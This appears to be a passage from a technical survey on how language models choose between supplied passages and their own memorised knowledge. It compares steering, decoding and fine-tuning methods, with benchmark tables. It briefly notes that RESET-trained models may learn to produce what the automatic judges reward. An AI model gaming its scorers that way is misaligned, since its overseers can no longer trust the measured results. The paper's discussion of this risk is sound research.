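To test the method, Wang and colleagues kept questions that the large model had answered correctly without a supplied passage, and wrote passages supporting a false answer. The model then had to choose between its original answer and the false one. They scored how often it chose the false answer on a scale from 0 to 100, giving more weight to questions they considered harder. Random choice would score about 50.

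| Method | Llama 3 70B, MuSiQue | Llama 3 70B, PopQA | Qwen2.5 72B, MuSiQue | Qwen2.5 72B, PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.1 | 34.3 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Changed prompt | 53.1 | 57.1 | 52.3 | 54.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 37.0 | 32.7 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| COIECD | 38.4 | 34.8 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Proxy models | 66.7 | 66.2 | 89.3 | 92.2 |

Context-aware decoding raised Qwen's test scores by about 25 points and slightly lowered Llama's. Wang and colleagues explain the method's failures by arguing that a passage hardly changes the probabilities that large models assign to possible next words. That may be true of Llama, but the Qwen model is just as large, so a developer can't predict the benefit from a model's size and has to measure it. On Llama, changing the prompt worked far better and needed no access to those probabilities.

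The proxy models did best in every column, but the test suited them. With two fixed options, the method has to change only one choice, and the model's original answer is always shown. In a long reply, the method would have to steer every token without damaging the text.

Without steering, Llama chose the false answer on 55% of the MuSiQue questions when the passage was a single sentence and on 30% when it was a paragraph with supporting arguments. The shorter passage was also more persuasive in the other three combinations of model and question set. This conflicts with Xie and colleagues' earlier finding that ChatGPT gave the false answer less often when they shortened the passage. Some of the planted answers here belonged to the wrong category, and a longer argument may have made their absurdity more obvious, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

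Steering also worked in the other direction. At α = −2, the score fell by 15.9 points for Llama and 32.8 for Qwen, which means both relied more on memory. Few other methods can shift a model both ways with a single number. A company could set a high α for its own contracts and a low one for pages from the open web.

Strong steering reduces general ability somewhat. On part of MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen's average was 86.5% without steering, 83.1% at α = 2 and 85.0% at α = −2. The loss at α = 2 was largest in the humanities, at about four points. At α = −0.5 the average didn't change.

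The small proxy models don't have to be very capable. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, proxies with 3 billion parameters worked about as well as proxies with 7 billion, though proxies with half a billion had little effect. The large model needs no retraining, but each proxy had to be trained on 7,568 examples. The proxies also have to split text into the same tokens as the large model, at least in the standard version. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API, which gave scores for only the five most likely tokens. This was enough for two-option questions, and the model's result on MuSiQue rose from 51.2 to 93.5 at α = 2.

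This method suits an organisation that runs its own large model, has sources of very different quality and has the resources to maintain two more models. The organisation still has to choose α for each kind of source. Wang and colleagues leave choosing α automatically to future work.

### A direction inside the model

*Controllable Context Sensitivity* looked for the place where a model settles which source to follow. The work on Llama 3.1 8B had five steps:

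1. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to follow the false passage or ignore it.
2. They fine-tuned the model on this task so that it would switch reliably. After fine-tuning, the Llama model and its counterparts from the Mistral and Gemma families reached a pair accuracy of 85 to 95%.
3. They ran both prompts of a pair and copied internal results from one run into the other, to see which layers could reverse the answer.
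4. They searched one of these layers for a single direction that carried the choice.
5. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along that direction by hand.

Step 3 is called activation patching. The researchers copied only the output of the attention components at the last token before the answer. Copying this output from layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the answer from "London" to "Paris" or the reverse.

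These layers might have contained the answer itself or only the decision about where to get it. The second fits better, because the probability of the passage's answer stayed low until after layer 24. The model seems to choose the source about halfway through its 32 layers and retrieve the answer later. Rana found that bans on words failed in the late layers of a different model.

Step 4 rests on the fact that a model's state after each layer is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. A direction *u* is a line through that space. If *h* is the state after layer 16, the part of *h* along the line is *(u · h)u*. The method replaces this part with a chosen value *c* and leaves the rest alone:

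*new h = h − (u · h)u + c · u*

If the state had only two numbers, (3, 4), and *u* were the first axis, setting *c* to 6 would give (6, 4) and setting it to −6 would give (−6, 4). The researchers trained *u* on pairs that the model had answered correctly under both instructions, to find the direction along which copying one value between the two runs was most likely to reverse the answer.

Setting *c* to 6 makes the model follow the passage, and setting it to −6 makes it follow its memory. The fine-tuned model had a pair accuracy of 83% when steered this way without written instructions, compared with 95% when given written instructions without steering. Changing one value in one layer therefore recovered most of the effect of the instruction.

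The direction also worked in models that had never had this training. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 73%, well above its score with written instructions. The base model, which has no instruction tuning, scored 0% without examples, but with ten examples in the prompt, steering worked better than written instructions. Steering was less effective on a base model that the researchers had fine-tuned separately, perhaps because its weights differed most from those of the model in which they found the direction.

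They then measured how far apart the two instructions placed each version of the model along this line. Versions with a larger separation did better at the task, with a correlation of 0.91. Mistral and Gemma each had a similar direction, but the values that work for one model can't be used for another. Gemma needed 150 to follow the passage and −100 to answer from memory, while in Mistral the signs were reversed.

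These results suggest that the choice of source is partly separate from the answer, and that fine-tuning teaches a model to use a switch it already has. The evidence is causal because changing the switch's value changes the answer. A model that can answer from either source may therefore still use the wrong one because the written instruction doesn't change that value enough.

The tests use short factual questions, each with one passage and two possible answers, so they can't show how well the switch would work on more complex tasks. Under a "document first" rule, the choice of source would instead depend on whether the passage contains an answer. A summary may need a figure from the document in one sentence and general knowledge in the next, and nobody has shown that one fixed setting of the switch would work for both.

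Steering and fine-tuning both worked better when the model could copy the answer from the passage. In an arithmetic test, some passages gave a false result for the whole sum, such as (5 + 1)/2 = 7, and others only for a part, such as 5 + 1 = 8. The models did worse on the second kind, where they had to carry the false value through the rest of the calculation. Updating a payment deadline after the contract date changes is a task of this kind. The researchers leave open whether the direction affects other behaviour, such as following instructions in general.

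For now, the method is more useful for studying models than for running a service. A developer would need access to the model's internal state and a set of paired questions, and would have to repeat the search for each family of models. The effort is worthwhile mainly when an open model answers many short questions and has to switch between sources often.

### Gains in one setting and losses in another

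A method that makes a model follow passages may also make it follow useless ones. The CUB benchmark was built to detect this, and Hagström and colleagues used it to compare seven methods on nine models, from GPT-2 XL to the 111-billion-parameter Command A. They used data from CounterFact, Natural Questions and DRUID, a fact-checking dataset of real claims and web evidence.

Their score depends on the type of passage. If the passage is relevant, the model should give the passage's answer, even if that answer is false. If the passage is irrelevant, the model should keep its closed-book answer. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's scores with the six methods that don't retrain it. NQ stands for Natural Questions, and "supporting" passages contain the correct answer.

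| Method | NQ, supporting | NQ, conflicting | NQ, irrelevant | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 84.5 |
| Best of twelve prompts | 75.8 | 66.7 | 29.1 | 98.6 | 35.3 |
| Relevance check and revision | 66.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 | 11.6 | 100.0 |
| COIECD | 76.2 | 60.1 | 40.8 | 9.1 | 90.6 |
| ACD | 76.3 | 62.1 | 44.6 | 11.5 | 96.9 |
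| Memory heads switched off | 75.3 | 64.4 | 26.9 | 84.0 | 54.1 |
| Passage heads switched off | 76.4 | 66.1 | 30.9 | 27.6 | 82.8 |

The last two methods switch off attention heads that help the model recall facts or use the passage. Hagström and colleagues chose the prompt in the second row by trying six written by people and six written by a language model, then keeping the best for each model and question set.

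On CounterFact, changing the prompt raised the score on conflicting sentences from 25.9 to 98.6 but lowered the score on irrelevant sentences from 84.5 to 35.3, so the model had become more likely to use any passage, relevant or not. On Natural Questions, the same method had almost no effect. The original CounterFact prompt contained only a sentence to complete, whereas the Natural Questions prompt already had instructions and examples. Hagström and colleagues therefore ask whether some of the more elaborate methods merely make up for a bad prompt. A developer should improve the prompt first and compare every other method with the improved version.

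ACD had the mildest trade-off on Natural Questions. It raised the score on irrelevant passages by 13.6 points, lowered it on conflicting ones by 2.9 and left it unchanged on supporting ones. The relevance check raised the score on irrelevant passages by 42.3 points but lowered it by 10.1 on supporting passages and 12.8 on conflicting ones. The relevance check affected Command A similarly, raising its score on irrelevant Natural Questions passages from 28.9 to 58.8 and lowering its score on conflicting ones from 62.7 to 49.7.

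Switching off heads can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on datasets other than the one used to choose them. The researchers identified the heads on CounterFact, then tuned how many to remove for each set of questions. On DRUID, where the model must judge a claim true or false or say the evidence is insufficient, removing passage heads lowered Qwen's accuracy from 54.1% to 2.7%. Qwen's scores suggest that it answered "insufficient" almost every time.

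A good score on using passages doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Of the methods in the table, the relevance check had the best average score on Natural Questions (63.9) but the lowest accuracy (42.9%, compared with 47.8% for the unmodified model). Its accuracy fell even on the irrelevant passages, from 47.1% to 40.9%. Some of those passages may have contained the answer. For 14% of them, at least five of the nine models switched to the correct answer after seeing the passage. In such cases, keeping a wrong closed-book answer counted as a success.

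Averaged over all the models, the gain from each method was close to zero on Natural Questions and DRUID, and no method was best for every type of passage. CUB's passages are at most a paragraph long. Only 0.4% of the DRUID passages are irrelevant, so CUB's results on irrelevant passages come from the other two datasets. CUB also doesn't test whether a model can set aside a relevant passage when a user asks it to, and ignoring a relevant passage always counts as a failure.

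The best method therefore depends on what a search system usually returns. Suppose that 80% of its passages support the correct answer, 5% conflict with the model's memory and 15% are irrelevant. Weighting Qwen's scores on Natural Questions by these shares gives an average of 68.9 for the unmodified model, 70.8 for ACD and 66.5 for the relevance check. If the search is worse and the shares are 40%, 10% and 50%, the averages are 52.5, 59.0 and 68.3, and the relevance check moves from last place to first. A developer can estimate these shares by reading a few hundred passages from the system's logs. Improving the search may take less work than changing how the model uses the results.

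## Training for instruction following and training for grounding

Developers who can retrain a model can change its behavior directly. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with good responses, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant. Grounding training uses examples whose answers come from a supplied passage. A model needs both to follow an instruction such as "use only the returns page", but a 2024 experiment suggested that each partly undoes the other.

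### The trade-off in "Dancing in Chains"

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, trained models on grounding data and instruction data, one after the other. The grounding data had about 510,000 examples, made up of questions answered with a phrase copied from a passage, questions answered in full sentences, and news articles with summaries. The instruction data had about 257,000 requests and responses from four public collections.

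Instruction following and faithfulness were each scored from 0 to 1. The instruction-following score came from GPT-4's ratings of replies to open-ended requests. For answers meant to be copied from the passage, faithfulness was the share that appeared there word for word. For summaries and free-form answers, a separate model judged how strongly the passage implied each sentence.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Meta's LLaMA-7B on the grounding data and then on the instruction data. In the other, they took Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already tuned on conversations, and trained it on the grounding data.

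| Model and second stage of training | Instruction score | Faithfulness of summaries and free-form answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded LLaMA-7B, then instruction data | 0.30 → 0.74 | 0.82 → 0.55 |
| Vicuna-7B, then grounding data | 0.79 → 0.49 | 0.43 → 0.82 |

Vicuna's instruction score fell by 37.9%. LLaMA's answers resembled the reference answers about as much as before (0.32, down from 0.34), so the model could still do the task but added material that the passage didn't support. Its copied answers lost little faithfulness.

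Length could explain both losses. Responses in the instruction data averaged 305 tokens, compared with 6 to 76 in the grounding collections. A long answer has more room for unsupported claims, and GPT-4 may rate short answers lower.

For LLaMA, Wu and colleagues looked separately at answers no longer than the reference and answers more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, but more in the longer answers. For Vicuna, they looked at requests whose answers had stayed about the same length. The instruction score fell by 22.0% on these requests and by 36.8% on the unfiltered sample, so changes in length may account for up to two-fifths of the loss. This estimate is rough because the filtered sample also has a larger share of requests that suit a short answer.

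### An instruction that the model stopped following

The prompts for every grounded task contained the sentence "Do not include new information beyond the given passages." Wu and colleagues included it so that following instructions and staying faithful to the passages wouldn't conflict, since a model that gets better at following instructions should also get better at following this one. But LLaMA followed it less after instruction tuning, so the fall in faithfulness from 0.82 to 0.55 was also a fall in obedience. The instruction score did not measure this because GPT-4 rated only responses to requests that came without a document.

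The training data may explain these results more simply than a conflict between the two aims. Wu and colleagues kept the two kinds of data separate by removing instruction examples that came with a passage. LLaMA's second stage therefore trained it only to write long answers from memory, never to use a document. Vicuna's second stage trained it to write short answers from passages. If models lose skills that training no longer uses, the results would be the same even if the two aims were fully compatible.

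The best evidence for this explanation is that most of the trade-off disappeared when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data, without any new method. Vicuna then scored 0.80 for faithfulness on summaries and free-form answers, 0.02 below the model trained only for grounding, and 0.75 for following instructions, 0.04 below the original Vicuna.

### RESET, step by step

Wu and colleagues wanted to recover the rest. Their method, RESET, continues from the model trained on the mixture:

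1. Take a random subset of the training prompts of both kinds.
2. Have the model write several answers to each prompt under different sampling settings, such as seven levels of randomness.
3. Score every answer with automatic judges.
4. Keep the best answer to each prompt.
5. Train the model once through the winners, 8,000 in all, with small adjustments to the weights.

The score that decides the winner is

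*score = task performance + 2 × (instruction score or faithfulness)*

Each response's score is its task performance, meaning its similarity to the reference answer, plus twice its instruction score for open-ended requests or twice its faithfulness for prompts with a passage. Suppose one summary has a task performance of 0.5 and a faithfulness of 0.9, and another has a task performance of 0.9 and a faithfulness of 0.6. The first scores 2.3 and the second 2.1, so the model trains on the first, although the second is closer to the reference.

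In a second version, the researchers drew twice as many answers, used a weaker judge for the instruction score and kept only 2,000 winners.

| Training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, summaries and free-form | Faithfulness, copied answers | Instruction score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Grounding data only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Mixture | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixture, then RESET | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
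| Mixture, then RESET with 2,000 winners | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

A full sentence scores zero on this measure unless the passage contains it word for word, and Vicuna hadn't learned the prompt's format, so its 0.10 in the top row doesn't mean that it invented 90% of its answers. The 0.85 for the first version of RESET may be an error, because its three component scores average 0.88.

The paper's headline gains over mixed training are 18.8% and 31.3%, but each figure matches the result on a single dataset. The better version gained 15% on average across the three free-form datasets. Some of that gain may come from the model learning to produce what the scorers reward, because the same kinds of automatic judge picked the winning outputs and measured the results. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also tested on three datasets held out of training, which guards against memorised content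 but not against habits the scorers reward, such as copying whole sentences from the article.

### Training examples that don't need their context

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that a model's use of context can decline during instruction tuning even when every training example includes some. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B at many points during tuning on three public datasets. Two of their tests used passages that contradicted the models' knowledge. A third used override instructions, such as to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of the proverb's "fonder".

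Averaged over the tests, Llama 2's use of the context rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35% as it trained on a dataset called TULU. On passages about invented world events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. On the altered quotations, it peaked at 70%. Scores on standard benchmarks rose throughout, so a developer who watched only those would have trained past the peak. An explicit instruction to prefer the context didn't prevent the fall in context use.

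Goyal and colleagues then changed the training data to find the cause, using Llama 2 and a dataset called Alpaca:

- They removed the examples that mentioned countries or capitals and tested the model on false capitals. Use of the context still fell, so the model wasn't just memorising the facts in question.
- They kept only the examples that came with some context, about 30% of the total. It still fell.
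- They removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context. It barely fell.

The key factor is therefore whether the model needs the context to answer. If a passage says that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, the model has to read it to know which instrument she played, but if the passage is about Einstein, the model can answer from memory.

Early in training, examples like Emmy's produce the largest errors, and reducing those errors makes the model attend to the passage. Once the model handles these examples well, most of the remaining error comes from examples like Einstein's, and the model can reduce that error by relying more on memory.

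The researchers proved that this can happen in a much simplified model with one layer. Let *p(c)* be the probability of the passage's answer and *p(a)* that of the memorised one. The passage's share is

*M = p(c) / (p(c) + p(a))*

*M* rises in the first training step and falls in the second. The proof assumes a suitable step size and at least as many examples that need the passage as examples that don't. The proof shows that the mechanism is possible, and the filtering experiments suggest that it operates in real models.

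When the researchers added altered passages amounting to 10% of Alpaca, the model followed false biographies more often, but it did no better on the quotations, which tested a different kind of override. It also became worse at reading ordinary, true passages, with its accuracy on SQuAD, a standard reading test, falling from 76% to 62%.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, blame the same kind of example for a different loss. They tested eight open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on a harder version of the needle test about the sandwich in Dolores Park. Most of the instruction-tuned versions recalled less of the hidden sentence than the untuned versions did.

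Recall improved when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. For Llama 2 13B, it rose from 92.1% with the template to 95.8% without it. The tuned models could evidently still find the sentence, but they gave less attention to text marked as the user's.

Wang and colleagues trace this to training examples that the model can answer without the user's text, and they found that examples requiring that text are rare in common open datasets. The drop they measured is small for some models (0.6 points for Llama 2 7B). It is also a drop in reading only, because the hidden sentence doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training.

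Lee, Yoon and colleagues report in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained on examples with context ground their answers better but store and use less parametric knowledge. They do worse on knowledge-heavy questions that come without a document. A shop would accept that loss in its chatbot, but it is unacceptable in a general assistant because some users will ask for an answer from the model's own knowledge.

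### Tuned models and terse false claims

These explanations suggest that tuned models should resist false passages more than untuned ones. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, found that this depends on the passage. They compared the untuned and tuned versions of three small models and stated each false fact in two ways. The terse version stated the fact once, for example "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", then repeated the sentence without its last word. The coherent version added invented evidence, such as an NBA career for Messi. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model followed the false claim.

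| Model | Terse, untuned | Terse, tuned | Coherent, untuned | Coherent, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning made all three models much more likely to reject the terse claim, but they still followed the coherent one at least 88% of the time. This counts against the idea that tuning simply makes a model ignore its context.

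Some of the difference on terse claims may reflect repetition more than belief. Untuned models often continue a text by repeating it, so they may complete the second sentence by repeating the first, and tuning may weaken this tendency. The coherent passages also differed from the terse claims in more than coherence, because they repeated the false answer three to five times and ended with a question.

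The prompts also had no chat template, unlike those a deployed assistant receives. Much larger assistants mostly adopted the bare false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's test, so a developer shouldn't count on the scepticism found in these small models.

Pandere and colleagues also found that largely the same attention heads influenced the choice of source before and after tuning, but with different strengths. Switching off five heads that favour the context lowered the untuned Gemma's rate on terse claims by 83 points, while switching off five random heads from the same part of the network changed almost nothing. The overlap in heads before and after tuning fits the earlier finding that one internal direction controls the choice of source in both tuned and untuned versions of a model. If tuning only adjusts a mechanism that the model already has, further training should be able to adjust it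 again.

### Training a model to trust the context: Context-DPO

Bi and colleagues made that adjustment towards the context. They started from chains of facts about well-known subjects. One chain says that the footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom, whose head of state is Charles III. They had GPT-4 write passages containing the facts and then replaced some of the names. In the altered passage, Moore is an American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić.

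For each question, such as who heads the state of which Moore is a citizen, they built two responses. The faithful one reasons from the passage to Komšić, and the stubborn one reasons from the real facts to Charles III. Direct preference optimization, the method that Castricato and colleagues used against pink elephants, then trains the model to prefer the faithful response. For each pair, it minimises

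*loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(faithful) / p₀(faithful)) − log(p(stubborn) / p₀(stubborn))])*

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and *p₀* is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the original model. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the faithful response becomes more probable relative to the stubborn one.

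The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the passage before and after this training.

| Model | One altered fact, before | After | Several altered facts, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 92.3 | 38.8 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 69.7 | 21.7 | 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 78.6 | 14.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 74.3 | 10.0 | 54.9 |

The paper's largest headline gain, 280% for Qwen2, is an average of relative gains and is high in large part because the starting point was only 10.0%, though the gains in percentage points are still large. Ordinary fine-tuning on the faithful responses alone added less than two points on the questions with one altered fact, so the contrast with the stubborn response seems to matter.

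The training also helped with replacement instructions. On MQuAKE's questions about edited facts, accuracy with one worked example rose by 5 to 21 points. This is better evidence than the table above, because the edits come from a different dataset and take a different form. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), other researchers add the same data to a RAG model's training so that the model doesn't start relying on its memory again.

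Bi and colleagues checked for harm with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and scores changed by at most slightly more than two points. This shows that the models kept their knowledge. But because the test's questions come without a passage, it doesn't show whether the models can still use that knowledge when a passage contradicts it and the user tells them to ignore the passage.

In every training pair, the better response follows the passage. The model is never trained on a case in which an instruction should change the choice, so the simplest rule it can learn is to follow any passage. A prompt that includes "ignore the passage" looks almost the same as the prompts on which the model learned to follow it. The main experiments don't include such a prompt, so the size of the effect is unknown. Developers who use this method should measure pair accuracy before and after training.

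### Training a model to switch

To learn to switch between answering from the prompt and answering from its own knowledge, a model needs training examples in which the correct answer depends on the instruction. *Controllable Context Sensitivity* fine-tuned three open models on such examples, and they then switched reliably on short factual questions.

Wang and colleagues trained a switch that works in one direction. An earlier version of the model, already tuned, first measures how much each response in the training data depends on the user's text:

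*dependency = average, over the response's tokens, of the attention paid to the user's text*

One training method finds the attention head that gives the most attention to the user's text. If that attention is above a chosen threshold, a program adds a special marker to the request. During training, the model learns to associate the marker with requests that need close reading, and a developer can later add it to any prompt. Three models trained this way did better than models with standard tuning on four tasks that depend on context, and about as well on general tasks. The marker is meant to increase attention to the context, and the method has no equivalent marker for setting the context aside.

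A small change to Bi and colleagues' preference pairs could train a model both to use a passage and to ignore it. Each passage and question would appear twice, once with "answer from the passage" and once with "ignore the passage", with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in the second copy. Only the instruction would then determine which response is preferred. Some passages should also lack the answer, so that the model learns to abstain under "document only" and to answer from memory under "document first".

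The same design would work for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. The instruction would vary at random, and the model would be rewarded for giving the answer from the source that the instruction names. If an agent is instead rewarded for correct answers and its search results are usually right, it has little chance to learn when to distrust them. This may be why the search agents in Zhou and colleagues' comparison repeated planted answers so often.

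Whichever method a developer chooses, the training data should vary in form as well as in direction. Training on Goyal and colleagues' altered passages improved obedience on similar passages but not on the quotations, so a model trained to switch on short factual questions may not switch when it writes a summary.

### Does the trade-off appear in larger and newer models?

Researchers have shown the two-way trade-off, RESET and context-parametric inversion only on models with about 7 billion parameters, and Context-DPO only on models with 7 or 8 billion. No comparable experiment tracks a larger model through both kinds of training. The available evidence for larger models comes from comparisons of finished products, mainly in two tests of models released by the end of 2025.

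In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) tested 13 models and settings on 600 customer-service questions from their company, Yellow.ai. Each prompt contained retrieved passages and detailed rules on scope, format, tone and procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the broken rules and sorted the answers into correct, hallucinated (containing information the passages don't support) and abstained.

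Models that broke fewer rules tended to hallucinate less, which suggests that following instructions does not come at the expense of grounding. GPT-5 broke the fewest rules (660) and was among the models with the fewest hallucinated answers (3%), while Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the most (1,330) and hallucinated in 8%. Over all 13 entries, the correlation between broken rules and hallucination is about 0.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears both with and without reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, it broke 1,094 rules instead of 1,202, and its hallucinated answers fell from 8% to 3%, though it abstained more often (15% instead of 11%).

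The measurements are rough. Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge and one of the models ranked, coming third for compliance. By definition, an answer is correct only if the model also follows all instructions, but GPT-5 had 88% correct answers even though it broke more than one rule per question on average, so the judge can't have applied that definition strictly.

The FACTS Grounding benchmark combines instruction following and grounding in one score. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version, which has updated judges. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, an instruction to answer only from it, and a request for a long answer, such as a summary. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge whether the document supports every claim that needs support and whether the answer does what the user asked. An answer that fails either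 check counts as wrong. For example, if the user asks for the main reasons revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3" fails even if the document supports it.

This guards against a model that earns a high faithfulness score by saying very little. Seven models appear in both tests:

| Model | Broken rules (Tripathi and colleagues) | Hallucinated answers (Tripathi and colleagues) | FACTS Grounding score |
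| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 660 | 3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 700 | 4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 4% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 756 | 4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 7% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 812 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning in the first test | 1,202 | 8% | 69.9% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both tests, so the two aims are compatible in practice. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke many of the company's rules but scored high on FACTS. Its score may be inflated because it is one of the FACTS judges and models tend to favour their own answers, which is why Cheng and colleagues use two judges. Following rules on tone and format may also be a different skill from staying within a document.

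Newer models didn't always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5. A trade-off in training could cause these drops, but so could many other changes between versions. The combined score doesn't show whether the failed answers contained unsupported claims or missed the request.

A score near 70% is closer to perfect than it looks. On 320 answers that people had also rated, the two judges accepted only 83% and 73% of those that people considered grounded. If the judges were equally strict in the main test, a model whose answers were all grounded and relevant would score about 78%. The judges also accepted some answers that people had rejected, so small differences between models mean little.

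A model may pass FACTS Grounding without being able to switch between the document and its own knowledge, because every prompt tells it to stay within the document. A developer could test whether training has made a large model lose that ability by running the same documents with the instruction "set the document aside and answer from your own knowledge", and repeating both versions at several points during training.
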